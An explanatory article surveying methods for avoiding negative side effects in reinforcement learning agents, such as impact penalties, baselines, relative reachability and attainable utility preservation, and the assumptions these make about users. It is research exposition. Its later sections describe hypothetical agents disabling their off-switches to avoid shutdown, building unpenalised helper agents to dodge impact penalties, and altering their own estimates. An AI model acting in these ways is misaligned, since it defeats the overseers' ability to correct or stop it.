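# Avoiding negative side effects in reinforcement learning agents: the methods and what they assume about users

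## What side effects are and why task rewards miss them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by reward. The agent receives a number for each action and learns over many attempts to make the total as large as possible. A designer writes the rule that produces the numbers. For a robot that carries boxes across a room, the rule might add points for each box delivered and subtract points for each second that passes. This rule is a task reward because it scores only the assigned job. If the robot breaks a vase on its way across, the score stays the same. The broken vase is a negative side effect, an unwanted effect of an agent's actions that its task reward does not count.

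Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states (for a robot, where it stands and whether it holds a box), a set of actions, the probability that each action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the present state and action. An MDP often also includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state. Training is a search for an optimal policy, which is one with the highest expected total reward.

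### A robot, a box and a rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as it can, with a rug in the way. For illustration, suppose the robot can cross the rug in 4 steps and permanently dirty it, or go around it in 6 steps, and the only reward is −1 per step. Crossing earns a total reward of −4 and going around earns −6, so the optimal policy is to cross the rug and dirty it.

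Training worked here, and the robot found the best policy for the reward it had. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) counts only the side effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the given reward. A robot that knocks things about because it is still learning has a different problem, known as safe exploration.

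Whether the robot should cross the rug depends on how much the owner minds the dirt, even when the room, the robot and the dirt are the same. Suppose the owner thinks the dirt is as bad as *p* extra steps. Crossing is then as bad as taking 4 + *p* steps, and going round takes 6, so the detour is better whenever *p* is more than 2. An owner who wants the box quickly and has a worn-out hall rug might put *p* at 1, while the owner of an heirloom might put it at 10.

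Tolerance is how much of a side effect a given person accepts in return for the task being done. Saisubramanian and colleagues represent it with a user-specific parameter, θ, so the penalty for a side effect depends on the path the agent took, the environment and θ. They add that an owner might put up with some dirt if avoiding the rug took ten times as long. In the example above, a detour of 40 steps would take the robot 36 extra steps to save a rug worth 10, so even the owner of the heirloom should let it cross.

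### Kinds of side effect

A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task without ever causing it, and unavoidable otherwise. Dirtying the rug is avoidable because the robot can go around it. If the rug ran from wall to wall, dirtying it would be unavoidable. The definition sets no limit on how inefficient the alternative policy can be, so dirtying the rug still counts as avoidable if going around it requires a 40-step detour, though hardly anyone would want the robot to take it.

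Effects that a task requires are easy to confuse with side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two cases. In one, an agent hurrying from A to B would break a vase that it could walk around in slightly more time. In the other, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, but only the broken vase is a loss that anyone would complain about. A ban on all irreversible actions would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette.

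Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar give a fuller classification in their 2021 survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, which sorts side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A self-driving car splashes pedestrians; a self-driving car misses a construction worker's hand signals |
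| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Marks on a wall, which someone can paint over; a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Puddles on one road; puddles on every road to the destination |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Dirt from pushing boxes is common where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | A robot that slips scratches the wall only some of the time |
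| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's sensors may pick up a scratch, with no information that people mind it |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or does not | Dirt on the rug leaves the box delivered |

The right remedy depends on how severe the side effect is. When it is safety-critical, the maker withdraws the system, redesigns it and tests it again. In the survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects, such as those of the splashing car, are bad enough to need attention but too minor to justify taking the product off the market. Most of the research addresses these intermediate effects, and the 2022 paper on the rug explicitly excludes safety-critical ones. Its methods put completing the task ahead of avoiding the side effect, which is reasonable for a rug but would be unacceptable if pedestrians could be hurt.

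Exclusivity largely explains why side effects go undetected. The first round of tests reveals damage that stops the robot from finishing its task, but if the robot finishes despite the damage, its score indicates success.

### Why the designer cannot list them all

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the problem its modern statement, listing negative side effects first among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. In its example, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer would have to think of everything else it could harm in a large environment. Anything the designer leaves out has a value of zero by default, so an objective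 about one part of the world may, in the paper's words, "implicitly express indifference" about the rest. The robot would then ruin a rug to save even a hundredth of a step.

Amodei and colleagues argued that side effects are similar across very different jobs, so a general method for avoiding them might carry over from one job to the next instead of leaving the problem to each designer. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. The argument is still relevant beyond robots. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes software agents that work across applications and do more than the user asked, with effects that are harder to reverse.

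Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that even a more diligent designer could not finish the list, for reasons drawn from the economics of contracts. People who draft contracts cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking through the ones they can foresee takes time and money, and some conditions cannot be described clearly enough to enforce. Reward designers face versions of all these limits. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where translating human values into a reward function adds a further difficulty.

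Human contracts work even when they leave things out. A person paid by the box to carry boxes will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by an implied term. Law and custom fill the gap in the agreement, and the mover expects blame or a bill for the breakage. A robot has only the terms written into its reward. Adding "never break a vase" to the reward wouldn't help much, because the implied term depends on the situation. Nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but those same patients may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to them.

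Some side effects also go unnoticed until the product reaches its users. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The survey gives this as an example of a design choice that looked innocuous in early tests, with the problem emerging only after the product went on sale in Asia.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about how much harm can result when a reward omits things a person values. It models a world with several attributes that a person values, all limited by a shared constraint, so that more of one eventually means less of another. The agent's reward includes only some of them. If the agent's optimisation converges to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent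 could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and earn more reward, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feed sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the agent sets those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14. A second theorem shows that, under a further condition on preferences and constraints, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off if an attribute the reward omits can fall far enough.

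This result is strong, but it assumes that attributes compete for the same resources and that the agent keeps optimising to the end. The robot with the rug does limited damage because it stops once it has saved its two steps. The plain argument about the vase is enough for household robots, and the theorem matters more for systems that optimise hard and for a long time. Even listing every attribute people care about might not be sufficient for those systems. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all of these attributes and finds conditions under which the result can still be catastrophic.

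### Two families of method, six assumptions

Lindner and colleagues split the ideal reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how to treat the environment in any task. Designers can usually write the task part, but the environment part has to cover everything that should stay as it is. Methods for avoiding side effects are substitutes for writing the environment part by hand.

One family of methods reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how far it has moved the world from a baseline. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), this baseline is often the world in which the agent takes no action. Designers don't have to list vases or rugs in advance, because a broken vase and a dirty rug are both changes. However, these methods may penalise a change nobody minds just as heavily.

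In the other family of methods, the agent infers what the user minds or asks. It might take the tidy state of a room as evidence of what the occupants want, or it might request approval, corrections or demonstrations and learn a penalty from the responses. The two families can also be combined. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a large penalty as a sign that the agent should stop and ask.

Both approaches take certain things for granted about the people they are meant to protect:

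1. The world as it would be without the agent is acceptable.
2. Side effects trade against task performance at a rate that someone can fix in advance.
3. Tolerance is stable and alike across users.
4. Users notice side effects and report them correctly.
5. Users will keep giving feedback.
6. The user speaks for everyone affected.

The assumption that it is best to leave the environment undisturbed goes back to Amodei and colleagues, who reason that people have already arranged their surroundings fairly well, so a random change is more likely to hurt than to help. This seems right for a furnished room, but it is much less convincing for a car on a motorway, where an agent that suddenly does nothing will probably crash.

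Krakovna and colleagues scale the side-effect penalty by a single fixed number, which lets an agent avoid breaking a vase but still break eggs to make an omelette. The number must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the seconds saved by breaking the vase, but small enough that the omelette is still worth making. Someone must choose it, even when task performance is measured in minutes and the side effect in cleaning costs.

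Saisubramanian and colleagues allow the tolerance θ to vary from user to user, but their box-pushing experiments use fixed penalties of 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones, with a cost of 1 per step. Those penalties would suit the owner of the heirloom rug but not the owner of the worn-out hall rug.

Papers sometimes state their assumptions about feedback explicitly. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, state that "human feedback is immediate and accurate, when available." They also give each form of feedback a fixed chance of getting an answer, no matter how many requests the user has already received, and call this a pragmatic choice. It is probably optimistic, given Poole and Mackworth's remark in the *Social Impact* section of their AI textbook that people do not want to evaluate a deployed robot continually.

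The assumption authors discuss least is that the user speaks for everyone, although Amodei and colleagues saw the difficulty at the start. They describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, and the splashing car shows how much the two can differ. The passenger, who is the user, saves time when the car drives fast through the puddle, but the pedestrian gets wet and isn't asked for feedback.

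## Theory of penalties for changing the world

Methods that penalise change compare the actual state of the world with a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The deviation measure d gives the distance between sₜ₊₁ and the baseline s′ₜ₊₁. The penalty weight is β, which other papers write as λ or μ. Most published proposals fit this form, as Lindner and colleagues note, so the baseline, the measure and the weight can be examined separately.

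### The low-impact proposal

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes an early version of an impact penalty, intended for systems far more powerful than a household robot. Such a system, if its goal were to filter spam from an account, could achieve it by shutting down the internet. The paper gives the AI the objective U = u − μR, where u scores the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ is the penalty's weight. The task score has an upper limit, because otherwise the AI could accept a huge penalty in exchange for an even larger score.

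The baseline is the world in which the AI never starts. The start signal travels through a wire in noisy surroundings, with a tiny chance that the noise blocks it, so that this world has a definite probability. If X is the event that the signal arrives, the penalty R measures how much the likely future given X differs from the likely future given not-X.

Taken literally, the two futures always differ, since switching on a machine moves atoms around. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each possible world w by a list of values, V(w), and ignore all other detail. The list covers millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

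R = max over w of |P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | not-X)|

which is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any such list. With so many unrelated variables, an AI should find it hard to gain much power without shifting some of them.

Comparing probabilities also keeps the penalty small for accidental effects. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and serving apricots instead of biscuits helps to change the winner. Nobody could have predicted which way the breakfast would sway the vote, so the choice of food hardly changes the probabilities.

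This was a proposal on paper. Later methods kept the subtraction and looked for baselines and measures that a program could compute.

### Three baselines

Most later methods replace the AI that was never turned on with a no-op, an action that has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. A no-op is not quite equivalent to never turning the AI on, because an idle agent can still affect things by being there.

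The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began work. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken only no-ops since then. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then taken a no-op.

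In a room where nothing moves except the robot, the starting state and the inaction baseline both contain a clean rug. Under either baseline, a robot that dirties the rug on its second step is penalized for the dirt on that step and every later one. Under the stepwise baseline it is penalized once, because from the third step on the rug would stay dirty even if the robot did nothing.

### Measuring the deviation

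One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣ^N]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γᵣ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the best route takes exactly 3 steps and γᵣ is 0.9, reachability is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If γᵣ is 1, reachability is the best available chance of ever arriving. The unreachability penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline. It hits its maximum of 1 at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the next ninety-nine.

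These measures depend on direction, since going from clean to dirty is quick but going back may be impossible. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers planners that instead use a symmetric distance, which is the same in both directions. It proves that if a plan covers H stretches of action, an irreversible outcome adds at most 3H to the plan's cost, however long the episode lasts. Such a planner can choose a short route that risks permanent damage over a longer, safe one.

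#### Relative reachability

To make a hundred broken vases cost more than one, Krakovna and colleagues look at everything else the agent can still reach, as well as the baseline. Their relative reachability measure is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. For each x, the formula takes the loss in reachability compared with the baseline and counts any gain as zero. The result is the average loss.

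The robot with the rug can cross it in 4 steps or go round it in 6, with a reward of −1 per step. Suppose a state consists of the robot's position and whether the rug is clean, and γᵣ is 1. While the rug is clean, the robot can reach every state. Once the rug is dirty, the robot can never again reach the half of the states in which it is clean. Reachability falls from 1 to 0 for those states and stays at 1 for the others, so the deviation is 0.5.

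Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives the 0.5β penalty once. Crossing the rug earns −4 − 0.5β and going round earns −6, so the robot goes round only if β is more than 4. Under the inaction baseline, a robot that dirties the rug on the second of its four steps is penalized three times, for a total of 1.5β, so any weight above 4/3 is enough to make it go round. A weight tuned for one baseline can therefore be wrong for another.

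Because the measure averages over states, each further piece of damage adds less to the deviation. Suppose the state also records whether a vase is intact. Breaking the vase after dirtying the rug removes half of the states that were still reachable, so the deviation rises by 0.25. Breaking a second vase would add 0.125. The measure penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but the hundredth adds almost nothing. It also penalizes damage to the rug as much as damage to the vase if either is the first thing damaged. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

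#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and charges it for changing how well it could do on them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could expect from auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. With ∅ for the no-op,

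PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − β · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The division by SCALE stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose one auxiliary reward is for a clean rug and another is for being near the far wall. Crossing the rug lowers the first value from 1 to 0 and raises the second from 0.5 to 0.8. The penalty is |0 − 1| + |0.8 − 0.5| = 1.3, but it would be 1 if only decreases counted. Dividing 1.3 by SCALE, which is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, means the robot loses about 0.87β. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) drops SCALE and averages over the auxiliary rewards, which gives 0.65β here.

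Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining capability as well as for losing it, to discourage it from hiding or disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to shut down can achieve almost nothing afterwards, so preventing the shutdown raises nearly all its auxiliary values. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also discourages more of the changes that people would welcome.

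The auxiliary rewards can be random and need not include the reward the designer should have written. Turner and colleagues reason that the ability to reach one goal tends to go along with the ability to reach others. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to achieve arbitrary goals will therefore often stay able to achieve the right one. Five random rewards were enough in small grid worlds, and a single one reduced side effects in the larger game SafeLife.

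#### The future-task reward

A more explicit reason for keeping options open comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Side effects matter, on their account, because someone may want the agent to do another job in the same place. They pay the agent a bonus for remaining able to do it:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one goal state. F(i) is the probability of that task, set to 1/|S| for every state. Vᵢ(s) is E[γ^Nᵢ(s)], where Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the best policy needs to reach the goal from s and γ is the discount factor. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise. The weight β now multiplies a bonus, which the agent loses by doing damage. For example, dirtying a rug rules out every future task whose goal includes a clean rug.

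A refined version adds a reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. It replaces Vᵢ(s) with

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

where s′ is the reference agent's state. The bonus for a task comes only when both agents have reached the goal. If γ is 0.9 and the robot needs 2 steps where the reference agent needs 5, the value is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, instead of 0.81. If the reference agent could never reach the goal, the value is zero, and the robot gains nothing by keeping that option open. In worlds without chance events, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

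### Setting the penalty weight

In the rug example, the weight β has to exceed 4, and it also has an upper limit if the robot cannot avoid the rug. Suppose that delivering the box earns 20 and staying put earns 0. In a room where the rug runs from wall to wall, the robot earns 20 − 4 − 0.5β by crossing, so it delivers the box only if β is below 32. Any weight between 4 and 32 works both in this room and in the one with a detour.

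Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of penalty weights that keep an AI both useful and safe may be narrow or empty. A designer might start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. But nobody knows in advance how small the steps should be. After a million harmless reductions, the next might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. There may be no useful range at all if the mere fact that the AI did something becomes news and affects policy or the economy.

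AUP's scaling at least sets an upper limit on the usable penalty weight β in simple cases. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every auxiliary value drops to zero at that moment. PENALTY then equals SCALE, so the agent's net reward for finishing is 1 − β. When β is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

Another answer is to let the weight move. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, point out that AUP offers no principled way to choose a weight and no guarantee about how often harm occurs. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers, which could be smaller language models or simple rules. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. After each action the system records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

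βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

The user picks α, the acceptable average loss, and η is a step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 1, a full loss raises the weight by 0.95 and each step without loss lowers it by 0.05, so nineteen steps without loss cancel one full loss. If the agent's default action is safe, the long-run average loss cannot exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The guarantee depends on a safe default because a high enough weight always drives the agent back to that action. Users can probably name an acceptable rate of damage more easily than the amount of reward they would give up to prevent it. But the weight rises only after something has gone wrong, so the method suits frequent small losses better than a single irreplaceable one, such as a broken heirloom.

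Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, largely removes the trade. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, which in order of priority are waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. The low-impact term adapts AUP to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in:

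−(1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here u₁ to u_k are auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, b is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, and b′ is its belief afterwards. If w₄ is the weight on low impact and w₅ the weight on the task, the proof requires

w₄ > (2B/c) · w₅

where B is the largest size the task reward can have and c is a number between 0 and 1. No choice can change the task reward by more than 2B, so an impact of size c always costs more than the task can repay. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, low impact needs more than 20 times the weight of the task. The cost is the flexibility that Krakovna and colleagues wanted for the omelette. An agent with these priorities would leave the eggs whole unless its auxiliary rewards happened to ignore eggs.

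### Interference and offsetting

Even with a good weight, the wrong baseline can make an agent behave strangely. The table shows the behaviour each baseline encourages in three cases from the two papers by Krakovna and colleagues.

| Case | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner, who will eat it | Takes the sushi away | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the sushi |
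| The agent earns reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks | Keeps the vase safe | Puts the vase back on the belt | Keeps the vase safe |
| The agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will break a vase unless it shuts the door | Shuts the door | Shuts the door | Leaves the door open |

Taking the diner's sushi is interference, which means stopping changes that other people or natural processes bring about. The formula counts eaten sushi as a departure from the starting state, regardless of who caused it. Without a reference agent, the future-task reward has the same fault, because eaten sushi rules out every future task that involves the sushi.

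Krakovna and colleagues (2020) define a formal test for interference. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the auxiliary reward remains. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. One example is a world with two states, where doing nothing leads permanently from state 0 to state 1 and one action keeps the world in state 0. With the basic future-task reward, the agent keeps the world in state 0 whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1), where F(s) is the probability of a future task that needs state s and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the agent does this unless future tasks that need state 1 are at least a hundred times as likely as those that need state 0.

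Adding the reference agent solves this problem in worlds without chance events. The exponent in the refined formula is the larger of the two step counts, so the agent can never earn more than the reference agent would earn alone. Following the baseline policy earns exactly that much, so no interfering policy can do better. Chance events complicate the argument. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not intervene on those occasions, and should avoid breaking the vase itself on all the others. This requires a baseline that reflects what this particular visitor was going to do, and it is unclear how anyone could find that out outside a simulation.

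An agent that puts the rescued vase back on the belt is offsetting, which means undoing its own earlier effects to return to the baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalized at every step. The agent collects its reward for the rescue, then lets the vase break to end the penalties. The stepwise baseline prevents this by penalizing each change only when the agent makes it.

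People want agents to do some offsetting, such as shutting the front door behind them so that a vase inside doesn't break. But the stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that point on. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the penalty for walking away is no larger than the penalty for going back to shut the door.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to a baseline of inaction from the start and using the task reward to discourage the agent from undoing its work. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is intact, not just when it rescues the vase, it loses reward by putting the vase back. They argue that this is fair to the designer, who only has to specify what the task is meant to achieve. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A large reward for staying in the finished state could make the agent ignore the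 side effects of being there. Many tasks have no finished state, since the reward builds up as the work goes on. And an agent that keeps earning reward after the job is done has a reason to resist being switched off.

They suggest drawing a causal graph of the task. The agent would not be allowed to offset anything that follows from reaching the goal, such as the vase surviving, but could freely offset everything else. This would distinguish the vase case from the door case. However, it requires a causal graph and a task with a definite goal, and they regard offsetting as an unsolved problem.

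### Delayed effects and unsafe defaults

The stepwise baseline also fails to penalize delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized. The usual fix is an inaction rollout. At each step, the agent simulates two futures, one after its chosen action and one after a no-op, and does nothing further in either. The vase breaks only in the future where the agent drops it, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

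Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter. Suppose that an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and that its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), while doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth γ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.996, these values are 250 and 249, so the basic AUP penalty for disabling the switch is 1. In a rollout, the agent also does nothing on the next step, so it shuts down and the difference is close to 250.

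One problem with rollouts is that they simulate no further actions by the agent, so an agent considering a jump cannot prepare for its landing in the simulated future. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. Rollouts also don't help in the front door example, because they penalize the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and shutting the door does not cancel the penalty.

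All of this assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which is false for a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, doing nothing from any moment on leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Using inaction from the start as the baseline is no better if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. A different default, such as following the road, would solve the problem for cars, but someone would have to write a new one for each kind of job.

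Some recent work fixes the default case by case. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) concerns software agents whose actions an insurer might have to price. A contract specifies in advance the no-op and the things that count, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. An action has a side effect if it changes the probable future of any of these and the agent cannot quickly and cheaply reverse the change by itself. Another possible default is to hand every decision to a person, an idea that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* credits to a 2021 blog post by Kosoy. That proposal uses the default to judge how well an agent performs, without attaching a penalty.

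Inaction baselines also fail in chaotic environments. If small movements eventually change the weather, almost everything the agent does leads to a world unlike the one in which it stood still. The agent will not move if the penalty has a high weight, and if the weight is low enough for it to move, the penalty for a disaster is hard to distinguish from the penalties for harmless differences. Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities should help, because the weather is about as unpredictable with the agent as without it. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues thought the idea promising but knew of no method that had implemented it.

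### Evasion through helper agents

An agent might also avoid a penalty by building another agent to do the damage. For example, the box-pushing robot could build a helper with no penalty in its reward, and the helper could drag the box across the rug. The stepwise baseline would not penalize the first robot at that moment, because the helper would have dirtied the rug whether or not the first robot acted then. The first robot could have been penalized only when it built the helper, and only if the rollout was long and accurate enough to include the dirty rug.

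*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out another gap in AUP, which is that both AUP and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options. A helper that obeyed the agent would make the agent more capable, and AUP would penalize that gain. But a helper that ignored the agent's later commands could become very powerful while the agent's own auxiliary values hardly changed, so AUP would barely penalize it.

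Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline handles this better, at least in principle. It compares whole worlds, and the helper exists only in those where the AI was turned on, so everything the helper does counts toward the penalty. Their worry is that the AI calculates the penalty with its own probability estimates and might alter the part of itself that produces them.

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe how several low-impact agents could together have a large impact. In their example, two AIs called Alice and Bob aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other, and each considers only the worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts its own answer as having little impact. Together they deflect the asteroid. The designers want this result, but harmful effects could combine in the same way. Armstrong and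 Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence to prevent unwanted combinations, and they call this a patch for one particular problem.

Nayebi models the creation of a sub-agent as an explicit action and requires every sub-agent to inherit the same five terms. Under that rule, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step at any point in a task of fixed length. The limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned the five terms and how well it plans.

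However, this protection depends on the rule being followed, and somebody could overwrite the terms in a sub-agent. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, because it would solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program ever stops), which is impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is still feasible. Inheritance therefore works for a robot that builds its own helper, but protects much less against outsiders who tamper with the helper.

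### Good changes and bad ones

Perhaps the most basic objection is that a penalty for change applies equally to good and bad changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for output. To limit side effects, the designer adds a penalty for the mass of waste released. Of the several reactions that make the product, one releases a small amount of toxic waste and another a larger amount of harmless oxygen, so the penalty favours the toxic one. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because a high weight closes the plant and a low one leaves the choice of reaction unchanged. The same penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if this cost nothing.

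AUP can in principle distinguish these cases, since the designer can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people care about. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that first learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. The values it learned from these tasks would later make its penalty sensitive to vases, mess and equipment. But Lindner and colleagues point out that choosing auxiliary rewards to cover everything that matters is close to the original problem of writing the full reward.

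Other work changes what the penalty counts. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and charges only for changes with negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) charges for harm to people. Its objective is

Y(a) − β · HR(X; a, a′)

where Y(a) is the outcome of action a, X describes the person's situation, and HR is the harm rate of a relative to a reference action a′. The harm rate is roughly how often people would have done better under a′. One of its examples is surgery for patients at an early stage of disease, where the complications can leave some of them worse off than a less invasive treatment would have.

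Counting harm this way can lead to contradictions when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show this with three treatments for tuberculosis. In a simplified case, three equally common types of patient score 1, 2 and 3 under treatment A, 2, 3 and 1 under treatment B, and 3, 1 and 2 under treatment C, where higher scores are better. Moving from A to B makes one type worse off and two better off, so B looks less harmful than A. By the same count, C looks less harmful than B. Yet moving from A to C makes two types worse off, so C looks more harmful than A. An agent that compares its options in pairs could therefore keep switching between them. If it instead compares every option with a fixed reference, its answers will depend on the reference.

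Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank options by expected utility, which always gives a consistent order. In the simplified case, all three treatments average 2, so they tie. For side effects, this approach would require a complete list of what people value, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

### What each design choice assumes about users

The baseline depends on the first of the six assumptions, that the world without the agent is acceptable, and each version assumes this in a different form. The starting-state baseline assumes that things were fine when the agent arrived. Inaction from the start assumes that they would have stayed fine. Inaction from the previous step assumes that whatever is about to happen is fine, even if the agent set it in motion, as with the open door. Krakovna and colleagues state that their baseline policy describes what happens by default and need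 not be safe. Bad outcomes that the agent did not cause do not count, so these methods do not cover an owner's expectation that the robot will catch a vase the cat has knocked off a shelf.

Choosing the weight relies on the second and third assumptions, that someone can fix the rate of exchange in advance and that users are alike. In the rug example, the penalty for a dirty rug is 0.5β, so an owner who thinks the dirt is as bad as *p* extra steps needs a weight of 2*p*. That is 2 for the owner of the worn-out hall rug (*p* = 1) and 20 for the owner of the heirloom (*p* = 10). If a manufacturer ships every robot with a weight of 10, the robot will take 2 extra steps to avoid the worn-out rug, which wastes the first owner's time. It will also dirty the heirloom to save 8 extra steps, although the second owner would have preferred the detour.

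Users have less to do with the deviation measure, since nobody has to watch the robot or answer its questions. The method assumes that what people mind roughly matches what the measure counts, whether that is lost states, the agent's own abilities or future tasks. If someone adjusts the measure to fit human values, by weighting states, choosing auxiliary rewards or naming protected items in a contract, the method also relies on the sixth assumption, because that person is deciding for everyone the agent affects.

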